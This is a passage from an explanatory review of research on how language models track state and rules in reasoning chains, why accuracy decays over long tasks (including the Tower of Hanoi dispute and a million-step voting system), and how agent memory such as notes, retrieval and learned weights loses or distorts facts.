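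Written reasoning could help here, because a model could list which words are neighbours and work out the grid step by step. Four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when they were given the coordinates. Removing written reasoning consistently lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy but sometimes raised that of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even with thousands of tokens of reasoning, the four models did not reliably work out a usable map from a walk, though newer models may do better.

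### Mystery Blocksworld

In a random walk the model has to discover the rules, but in Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, it is given them. The player rearranges stacks of blocks using four actions: picking up a block from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it. The player can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it.

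Mystery Blocksworld keeps the puzzle but replaces its vocabulary with unrelated words. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". "Block A is on top of block C" is written as A "craves" C. The prompt still includes the conditions and effects of every action. To attack a block, for example, the facts "province", "planet" and "harmony" must hold, which stand for the block being clear, the block being on the table and the hand being empty. The model therefore has the information it needs to predict what each action does, but it can't rely on what it learned in training about picking things up.

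Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, translated 300 four-block puzzles into 15 such vocabularies, or namings. They concentrated on QwQ-32B, an open model trained to write long chains of thought. It solved 96 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and 35 per cent under the first naming, while the average length of its reasoning grew from about 3,600 to 16,200 tokens. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without that training, fell from 38 per cent to zero.

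QwQ's success rate depended heavily on the choice of words. It solved 48 per cent of the puzzles under a naming with words like "banish" and "unmask", but only 5 per cent with the gardening terms "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune". It solved 7 per cent under an extra naming that reversed the usual meanings, so that "release" meant pick up and "grasp" meant put down. Kharlapenko and colleagues think that words with a coherent story of their own are harder to detach from their usual meanings. This fits the gardening result, but QwQ solved 27 per cent with an equally coherent cooking vocabulary, slightly above its average.

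When the puzzle's naming used random strings of letters, QwQ identified it as Blocksworld, used only about 2,000 tokens and solved 65 per cent of the problems. Its training data probably included a version of the puzzle, so the researchers left this naming out of their analysis of the model's activations.

### Different words for the same action

If QwQ works out what "attack" does in the puzzle, its activations for "attack" should come to resemble those for "plant" and "prosecute", which name the same action in other versions of the puzzle. To test this, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the activations for each action word over short stretches of reasoning. They then subtracted the average of all four actions, leaving what distinguishes each action from the others.

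Activations for the same action became more similar across namings. The similarity levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, roughly when QwQ stopped examining individual actions and began to combine them into plans. Kharlapenko and colleagues also stress that each word's activations moved away from the shared patterns for the other actions. That is partly a result of the subtraction, which makes the four shared patterns add up to zero. If the patterns have similar lengths, a vector that moves towards one must on average move away from the other three.

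Even in ordinary Blocksworld, where the four actions have familiar names, their activations began almost unrelated to the pattern shared by the mystery namings and moved towards it during the reasoning. The everyday meaning of "pick up" evidently differs from its role in the puzzle.

But the similarity could arise without any understanding of the puzzle. "Attack" and "plant" appear at corresponding points in plans for the same puzzles, and both often come just before the word for stacking. A network that mixes each word with its surroundings would therefore give them somewhat similar activations, as Arditi's mixing does for words on a grid.

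Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ's written reasoning to the base model on which QwQ was built, and found that the base model's activations adapted in nearly the same way as QwQ's, only slightly more slowly. They found the same general convergence in four other open models, one of them a base model. So models seem to acquire the ability to adapt their representations during ordinary pretraining rather than through training to reason at length, and the long chain of thought supplies the context that triggers the adaptation.

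This doesn't mean that the base model could have solved the puzzles, because it was reading text in which QwQ had already tried the actions and noted their effects. Producing such text is a separate skill. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a similar division in backtracking, where a model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. They computed a direction from a base model's activations. Adding this direction to the reasoning model derived from that base model made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. Training had apparently taught the model to backtrack using a representation that the base model already had.

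### Putting late representations into early reasoning

To see whether the adapted activations help to solve puzzles, Kharlapenko and colleagues collected them from around token 7,000 of successful solutions and inserted them much earlier, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, in 100 other puzzles. Wherever a renamed action or fact occurred, they changed its activation $h$ at one layer to

$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v$$

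and rescaled the result to the original length of $h$. The vector $v$ was the late representation of the same word, an average for the same action or fact over all namings, or random noise.

With the first naming, accuracy rose from 33 per cent to as much as 44 per cent at the best of four layers, the largest gain for any naming. (The 35 per cent above comes from the full set of puzzles.) Across 14 namings, the average gains at those layers ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest average gain came at layer 20 from the vectors averaged over all namings, while random noise at that layer lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

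The statistical support for these gains is weak. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested eight combinations of layer and late representation, and three showed gains that were significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test for improvement. None would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. All eight changes were positive, which is encouraging, but they came from the same puzzles, so they aren't eight independent results.

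The controls also make the result harder to interpret. In the first ten layers or so, even random vectors raised accuracy. The researchers suggest that noise disrupts the everyday meaning of words like "attack" before it can mislead the model. In another control, they shuffled the late representations, so that the word for picking up might receive the vector for stacking. This lowered accuracy between roughly layers 5 and 20, as expected if the correct match matters there. But from layer 30 onwards, the mismatched vectors helped about as much as the matched ones, so part of the late-layer gain may not depend on information about what a particular action does. The shuffled test covered fewer layers and namings than the main one, so it isn't decisive either.

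Two further experiments support a modest causal role for the adapted representations. In the first, Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the activations of the renamed words between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 with vectors built from the averages over all namings. QwQ did better with the correct vectors than with shuffled ones, though it kept reasonable accuracy even when every action received the same vector. In the second, they subtracted the adapted representations, which lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones did.

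The effects may have been small because the interventions changed at most 2,000 tokens of a chain that averaged 16,000. Afterwards, the model could still use the rules and its own notes to recover. But the experiments don't show that adapted representations are the main reason QwQ outperforms models that reason less. The interventions were also limited to one model and one small world, with four actions and rules spelled out in the prompt.

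### The text or the extra computation

A longer chain of thought gives a network both more text and more forward passes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two in *Reasoning as State Transition*. They studied seven versions of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model at different stages of training. They trained probes to predict the correct answer to a problem from the activation at the last token, before and during the reasoning.

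The probes did better than chance even before the model began writing. On the hardest multiple-choice logic puzzles, a probe on the pretrained model was right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. Later training did little to improve the probes' initial accuracy. On a set of multiple-choice competition mathematics problems, the best later model's written answers improved by 54 percentage points, but the probe improved by only 12. The improvement appeared during the reasoning, as the activations moved towards a state from which the probe could read the answer.

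Zhang and colleagues report that the meaning of the written text caused most of this movement. Extra computation alone wasn't enough to produce it, and differences between the models' weights had little effect. This agrees with what happened when QwQ's base model read QwQ's reasoning. But a chain of thought often nearly states the answer by its end, so a probe that succeeds there may show only that the network has read its own text.

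Activations can apparently also hold information missing from the written conclusion. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Mehrafarin and co-workers report that they copied activations from a chain of thought into another run of the model and could recover the correct answer even when the chain had ended in a wrong one.

### Reasoning without writing it down

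If the content of the text matters this much, a model that reasons in internal vectors has to learn to store that content somewhere other than text. Researchers have tried several designs for this.

Coconut (Hao et al., 2024) feeds the network's final vector back in as its next input instead of turning it into a word. Training starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with these vectors. Nobody knows the correct vector for an intermediate step, so the error signal has to travel back from the final answer through every vector. This makes training slow and limits how many vectors the model can use.

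Looped transformers repeat the same layers to gain depth without extra weights. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that if such a model carries out ten steps for every token it writes, next-token training scores only every tenth step, so the model may never learn the nine in between. *PAR* (2026) studies how to train looped models on tasks that require tracking a changing state, and reports that researchers can decode an intermediate answer from each repetition.

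Thinking States is the design from Amos and colleagues that tracked coin flips in sequences far longer than those it was trained on. It avoids the problem of missing labels by using words inside the loop. After each short chunk of input, a small one-layer network writes a thought, such as "tails", from the activations near the top of the model. The model then compresses the thought and feeds it in with the next chunk near the bottom layer. Because the thoughts are words, the researchers can supply the correct thought for every chunk and train on all the chunks in parallel.

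Amos and colleagues compared these approaches using small Qwen models. The last column of the table shows results for tracking several interacting variables, where the models trained on lists of up to 10, 20 or 40 updates and were tested on longer lists of up to 100. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | School mathematics | Two-step factual questions | Tracking variables, after training on 10 / 20 / 40 updates |
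|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 34.1 | 33.5 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Coconut | 32.7 | 33.7 | – |
| Thinking States | 42.2 | 54.9 | 34 / 87 / 98 |
| Written steps | 60.5 | 54.8 | 7 / 35 / 88 |

Thinking States still tracked variables better than written steps did after training on longer lists, and it matched them on factual questions. It did much worse than written steps in mathematics, although it ran 2.7 times as fast. On the mathematics problems, Coconut did no better than answering directly. A competing team got that result by running Coconut's published code with mostly default settings, so it may understate what the method can do.

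Writing out steps can also work on longer lists. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to track some kinds of state by writing steps, and that the algebraic structure of the updates determines how far the skill extends. The paper also describes a model that learns from its own solutions to problems of one length and can then solve problems twice as long. Repeating this process extends its range in stages.

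The success of Thinking States is weak evidence that a network would build a model of a problem by itself, because the researchers specified during training which facts it should record after each chunk. Coconut's vectors and the hidden repetitions of a looped model would be better evidence, since training need not specify what they contain. But a network is harder to train without labels for its intermediate steps, and in this comparison Coconut gained little from its extra computation.

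## Whether accuracy survives longer runs

Each step of written reasoning gives a model more computation, but it is also another chance to make a mistake. In March 2023 LeCun turned this into an argument against language models, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model feeds its own output back in as input.) Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting $n$ steps right is then

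$$P_n = p^n.$$

At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it takes about 693 steps. With any constant error rate above zero, this chance approaches zero as the task gets longer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. The number of steps after which the chance of success has fallen to $s$ is

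$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Raising $p$ from 99 to 99.5 per cent doubles the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, from 69 steps to 138. The same change would barely raise its score on a test of short questions, so progress can look slow on such tests while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

Both readings assume that all steps are equally hard, that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely, and that nobody corrects mistakes. The formula overestimates accuracy if one mistake does make others more likely, and underestimates it if the model can correct its mistakes.

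What counts as a step also matters. In an experiment that Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, a small Qwen model wrote an average of 16,731 tokens on each of 60 competition mathematics problems, then gave the right answer an average probability of 0.51. If any wrong token ruined the answer, the model would have needed an accuracy of about 99.996 per cent per token. Most wrong tokens probably do no harm. The argument that errors compound is stronger for tasks where each step depends on the one before.

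### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues built such a task and made it deliberately easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. This tests only execution, because the model doesn't have to choose the next word or recall the numbers from training.

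Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right almost every time when they answered without reasoning. But even the best, with 32 billion weights, had less than an even chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 per cent per turn to produce that result, far more than the models' error rate on the first turn, so their accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. The researchers also measured this directly. They scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't count against every later turn.

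Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, but models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect. Larger models had therefore mostly overcome the problem of context length, at least for 100 turns. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse every model did, and larger models were no less affected.

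Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. We might expect it from next-token prediction. A page of sums with many mistakes probably contains another one further down, so a model that has learned to continue text faithfully will make more mistakes after a page like that.

Training a model to reason removed this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have made them aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so mistakes in those answers didn't affect later ones. Models that don't reason also did better when the researchers deleted the earlier turns, which gives some support to the second explanation. Asking a model without this training to write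 out its steps did not remove the effect, and asking it to check its answers did not remove it completely.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models at the time, could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, with a correct total at least 80 per cent of the time. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 9,750 additions. But the order of the numbers doesn't affect their total, so a model can add them in groups, which is less simple to do with the swaps of five cups. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe good performance on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

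### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A few months earlier, a widely reported paper from Apple had reached a much more pessimistic result. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder by adding pieces, and checked every move with a simulator. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, so five disks take at least 31 moves and ten take at least 1,023.

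On easy puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored about zero on hard ones. Near the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles got harder, although they had most of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues then put a complete solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. They concluded that reasoning models have not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

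The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which was written by Claude Opus, according to its human author, Lawsen (2025). He later said that he had meant it as satire (quoted in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread*, 2025), but it makes an objection that is plainly correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as wrong for failing to do it.

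Lawsen's other main objection is that a complete list of moves may not fit within a model's output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not the moves for 13 disks. He also cites outputs in which a model said it would stop to keep the answer short. When he asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials.

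In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. They point out, and Lawsen concedes, that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the limit. With eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Shortening the answer could explain missing final moves, but not an error this early. The successful programs don't settle the matter either, because textbooks have printed solutions to this puzzle for decades and a model could recall one from memory.

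A constant error rate per move could explain the collapse at eight disks, but it doesn't fit the results for other puzzle sizes. Suppose that half of all eight-disk attempts have gone wrong by move 40. By the compounding formula, only 1.2 per cent would then reach the end. A model that makes each move correctly about 98 times in 100 would therefore score near zero, so such a score doesn't show that the model has stopped reasoning. However, the same error rate would predict success on only 58 per cent of five-disk puzzles, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every time. That model also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The risk of error therefore varies between moves, even though the rule behind them stays the same.

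Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output limit in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the only problem. Two copies of the model that took turns and discussed the puzzle did worse. They rarely broke the rules, but often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

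The River Crossing results show that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which needs almost 200 crossings. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. But the model often failed with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is far shorter and no such routine works. The number of correct steps in a row therefore depends both on how reliably a model repeats a routine and on whether it can find a solution when there is no routine to repeat.

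### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the same puzzle with 20 disks, getting all 1,048,575 required moves right. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that doesn't reason at length.

The system, called MAKER, asks the model for only one move at a time. Each request contains a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model must reply with the next move and the resulting position. A program then passes that move and position to a fresh copy of the model, which sees nothing else from earlier steps. Because the earlier replies are no longer in the context, mistakes in them can't influence later ones as they did in the running totals.

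The program also corrects errors by voting. For each move it collects at least three replies, and accepts an answer once it is ahead of every other answer by $k$ votes. If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the accepted answer is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If a model is 99.9 per cent accurate on each move and gives one reply per move, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. Requiring the chosen reply to lead by two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy, a lead of three gives only a 34 per cent chance, but a lead of four gives 98.9 per cent. Each extra vote in the lead reduces the error rate by a large factor, so the required lead grows only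 with the logarithm of the number of moves. LeCun's formula still applies, but to the error rate after voting.

Voting works here because the program applies it to single moves. If each copy of the model tried to solve the whole puzzle, a vote would usually produce no winner, because two long lists of moves rarely match exactly. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over complete answers only slightly increased the length of the tasks models could do.

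The vote also requires that copies don't make the same mistake. In an early check on 10,000 positions, two runs never failed on the same one. In the full run, some positions were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared errors by discarding any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs that the model had become confused. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

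The million-step result is mostly due to the program, which divides the task, stores the position, discards suspect replies and counts the votes. The researchers also supplied the strategy. For an even number of disks, the standard strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg along, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. Given the position and the previous move, the model has to apply two sentences of instructions and write down the result. A few lines of ordinary code could do the same, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to study execution, and they leave for later work whether a model can find the strategy or how to divide the task into steps.

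The experiment shows that a small model can predict the effect of one move in this world with about 99.9 per cent accuracy at any point in a very long game. This is a kind of dynamics model, for a world whose rules are in the prompt. The experiment also suggests that some of the earlier failures came from how the models had to keep track of the position. Shojaee and colleagues asked for a list of moves, from which a model has to work out where the disks are. MAKER's copies instead write the new position after each move, like the network that wrote down each arrangement of the cups.

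### When more reasoning stops helping

The compounding argument's third premise, that nobody corrects a mistake, seems false for reasoning models, which often write "Wait" and start again. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how much this helps. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to find every place where a solution reached an answer. They counted everything after the first answer as reflection.

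More than 90 per cent of these reflections ended with the same answer as before. In most cases, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, reflection used between 17 and 48 per cent of all tokens and added between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points to accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would be more useful.

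These figures make correction look rarer than it is, because the total includes every time a model confirms a first answer that was already right. If 80 of 100 first answers are right and reflection corrects three of the other 20, it has fixed 15 per cent of the mistakes. The figures also leave out errors that a model notices before it gives its first answer. Still, models seem to correct themselves much less than their reasoning suggests. When Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions with more reflection, accuracy rose by about four points, almost entirely because the first answers were more often right.

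Longer reasoning can coincide with lower accuracy. For three models of about 30 billion weights, Lei and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of programming problems rose until the reasoning reached about 15,000 tokens and then declined. The set contained only 62 problems, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. A model may also write more because it is failing to solve a problem, in which case the extra length results from the failure rather than causing it.

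Lei and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, that the model attends less to its earlier conclusions as they get further from the answer. They identified the few key conclusions in each chain of thought and inserted blank filler between these and the answer. When the distance grew by 40 per cent, the attention score linking the answer to the conclusions fell by 19 per cent in a Qwen model but only 3 per cent in a larger Gemma model.

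In another of their experiments, the Qwen model gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after its full reasoning. When they kept only a summary of the key conclusions, 1.4 per cent as long, the probability was 0.39. It dropped to 0.13 when the same summary followed thousands of random tokens. Adding the summary to the full reasoning raised the probability to about 0.55. So most of the useful content fits into a few sentences, but irrelevant text in front of them can make the model much less likely to answer correctly.

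InsightReplay, a proposed remedy for models losing access to their earlier conclusions, periodically interrupts the model and has it restate its main conclusions near the current point in its reasoning. With three rounds of this, accuracy improved in all 24 combinations of model and test, but by an average of only 1.65 percentage points. Losing access to earlier conclusions may be a real problem, but if InsightReplay fixes it, that problem accounts for only a small part of the models' errors.

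### Reasoning in pieces

The Markovian Thinker goes further and deletes the old reasoning. The model works in chunks of about 8,000 tokens, and each new chunk starts with only the question and the last 4,000 or so tokens the model wrote. ("Markovian" means that what happens next depends only on the present state, not on how it came about.) After the first chunk, each one has room for about 4,000 new tokens, so a chain of 24,000 tokens takes five chunks. The model never sees more than a third of that chain at once.

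On mathematics competitions, the model that Aghajohari and colleagues trained this way did at least as well as one that could reread all 24,000 tokens of its reasoning. When both models reasoned for longer than they had during training, the one that worked in pieces kept improving while the other levelled off. A version trained with chains of up to 96,000 tokens solved 49 per cent of the problems from one 2024 competition, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens.

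For these problems, a few thousand tokens of recent work can hold the whole state. Larger open models could often continue their reasoning after such cuts without any training for it, on programming problems and crosswords as well as mathematics. But 4,000 tokens is generous for a mathematics problem, where a few equations may contain everything that matters. If a task's state were larger than the carry-over, the model would have to drop something it needs or keep it somewhere else.

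### Long tasks as evidence

Real tasks aren't divided into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months on software tasks. By Sinha and colleagues' formula, each doubling requires a smaller improvement in accuracy per step than the last.

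Growth has since sped up. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Differences between models above that level therefore mean little.

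These results refute the compounding argument if it is taken to mean that language models can never do long tasks. But they are only indirect evidence about world models, because an agent can finish a long task without one. For example, an agent that writes software can run its program, read the error message and try again, so it doesn't need to predict what the program will do. The harness may also do part of the work, as MAKER's program did. The final score measures only whether the task succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the agent's expectations along the way were correct.

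The theorem that competent agents contain a dynamics model assumes competence at every goal up to a certain depth. A time horizon measures average success on one collection of tasks, so a long one doesn't show that the theorem applies. Most of these tasks are also in software, which the training data covers in great detail, so success on them is weak evidence that a model could learn the rules of an unfamiliar system.

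Failure on long tasks is just as hard to interpret. A network could have learned all 1,200 transitions of the five cups and still give the wrong arrangement after 69 swaps if it looked up the wrong entry one time in a hundred.

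## What stored notes and learned memory change

The program that solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi stored the disks' positions outside the model, so the model never had to remember them. A system that works for weeks in an unfamiliar place has more to remember, including what it tried, what happened and what it concluded. The four main ways to carry this information forward each tend to lose it at a different point.

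### One observation in four kinds of memory

Suppose again that on Monday a system switches lamp A on by hand twenty times and finds lamp B lit eighteen of those times. Two weeks later, someone asks what will happen to B if she switches A on.

With a *longer context*, the model still has Monday's log in its input, exactly as it was written. But the model may overlook one line among thousands, and the log eventually becomes too long to fit.

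With *retrieval*, software saves the log outside the context. When the question arrives, the software searches for saved entries similar to the question and adds them to the context. The log is still exact, but the search may miss it if many other entries mention lamp A and Monday's entry is headed "wiring test".

With *notes*, the model writes down what seems worth keeping and revises the file as it learns more. A note such as "A drives B, with occasional faults" loses the count of eighteen in twenty. If a later revision merges it with a note about lamps C and D, the result may be "the lamps drive each other", which nobody observed.

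With *learned memory*, the observation changes numbers inside the network. In test-time training, part of the network keeps learning while it reads. Titans, which Ali Behrouz and co-workers at Google described at the end of 2024, is a well-known design of this kind. In the simplest version, the memory is a matrix $M$ that should turn a key $k$ (here, a vector for "B when someone switches A on") into a value $v$ ("usually on"). Each new observation moves $M$ a step in the direction that reduces the error:

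$$M' = M - \theta\, \nabla_M \lVert Mk - v \rVert^2.$$

If $k$ has length 1 and $\theta = \tfrac12$, one step is enough to make $M'k = v$. Now suppose that the memory was empty before this and that a second observation arrives, with key $k_2$ and value $v_2$. If the two keys overlap by $c = k \cdot k_2$, looking up the first key now gives

$$M''k = (1 - c^2)\,v + c\,v_2.$$

With an overlap of 0.3, the answer is $0.91v + 0.3v_2$, so recalling the first observation also brings back part of the second. Titans also lets old contents fade, at a rate that depends on the input. If 0.1 per cent faded with every token, about 37 per cent would remain after 1,000 tokens. The full version of Titans uses a small network instead of a matrix. Later designs vary the loss, the forgetting and how often different parts update.

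A person can find an error in a file of notes by reading it, but can't do the same with memory stored in a model's weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports that memory trained into the weights worked well for recent facts but lost older ones, and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. Its proposed remedy is to answer from the weights and then check the answer against a text store.

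### Finding where a fact was lost

An agent with stored memory may answer wrongly because it failed to write a fact down, failed to find it, or misused it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by asking the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent uses its own memory as usual. In the second, a perfect search returns whatever the agent has stored about the question. In the third, the agent receives the original passages from its history. If accuracy were 40, 55 and 90 per cent respectively, faulty search would account for 15 points, faulty writing for 35, and faulty use of correct information for the remaining 10. Zhu, Ro and colleagues treat such figures as a guide to what needs repair, not as an exact division of causes.

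Ten memory systems were tested on histories of 50 to 200 sessions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions about how a value had changed, such as what a budget was before the last revision or how often it had changed, even when the whole history was in the context. As with the five cups, the model still has to follow the changes when it has a complete list of them. Replacing the model that maintained the notes also made some systems lose facts they had previously kept, while retrieval-based stores were barely affected.

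Notes can be flawed from the moment the model writes them. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark in a chat about something else, such as organising a garage, and a model then wrote notes for future use. Depending on the model, 78 to 100 per cent of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, compared with at most 5 per cent when the user had not made the remark. The effect on later answers was mostly weak, and only one of the five models, DeepSeek, clearly left out more information that the user needed than it did with notes from the same chat without the remark.

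Plausible errors do more damage than obvious ones. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its text memory every night. With clean material, it lost about 8 percentage points of recall overnight. The loss rose to 14 points when random text corrupted 40 per cent of the material, and to 21 points when the corruption altered details. Although its instructions never mentioned corruption, the model added 112 notes marking content as corrupted in one run with random text, but only one such note in the corresponding run with altered details.

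Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, finds that a memory can be worse than none if it keeps a wrong conclusion but drops the evidence. Models given such a memory tended to repeat the wrong conclusion confidently, whereas models with an empty memory declined to answer. Kwon recommends keeping the source and dropping whatever the model can work out from it again. The system with the lamps should then store "B was on in 18 of 20 trials" and leave out "A drives B". This works only where the source is compact and easy to identify.

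### Lessons that get worse with revision

To learn how a world works from its notes, a model has to combine many episodes into general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver uses a few examples to infer how one coloured grid turns into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. After each puzzle, the model received the correct solution and rewrote its file of lessons. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6 per cent of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

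The starting figure of 100 per cent is inflated because the test used puzzles that the model had solved. A larger repeat used 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. Its average accuracy on these was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent with lessons after one round, and 38.5 per cent after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall between the first round and the tenth, so repeated rewriting seems to lower accuracy.

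Zhang and colleagues also let coding agents inspect, revise and delete their own notes freely.

| Model | Accuracy without memory (%) | Best accuracy with memory (%) | Accuracy after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The paper describes every model as falling to or below its score without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its no-memory score. Chance would also produce some decline from the best score, since the highest of many measurements is usually a lucky one. Even so, GPT-5.5 finished ten points below its no-memory score.

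Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to three errors. The models grouped together puzzles that work differently, left out when a lesson applies, and wrote lessons that fitted only the recent puzzles when those were all alike. Agents that could choose between keeping raw episodes and summarising them mostly kept the episodes, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise.

### Raw records against distilled lessons

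Raw records don't always work better than distilled lessons. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B completed 66 per cent of tasks without memory and 73 per cent with all its logs of earlier attempts in the context. It completed 65 to 68 per cent with three methods that distil lessons, and also with smaller selections of the logs. One of the distillation methods reached 76 per cent when it could use correct solutions.

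Raw records of earlier attempts lowered a weaker model's score. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, scored 45.0 on household tasks without memory and 36.0 when the software retrieved two successful earlier attempts for each task. It scored 33.9 when the software added distilled lessons without checking them. The full system, which also checked what it had learned for consistency, scored 22.9 points higher than the model did with raw records.

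*AdaMEM* (2026) tested an agent that wrote itself a strategy at every step but had no stored attempts to draw on. It succeeded 34.8 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent for an agent without memory, and its strategies often rested on a misreading of what the environment had reported. An agent that retrieved stored attempts but wrote no strategy also did worse than one that did both. A model can go wrong by copying a record into a different situation or by following a lesson that isn't tied to what happened. Keeping the records and using them to write advice for the present situation avoids both problems, but it takes more computation at every step.
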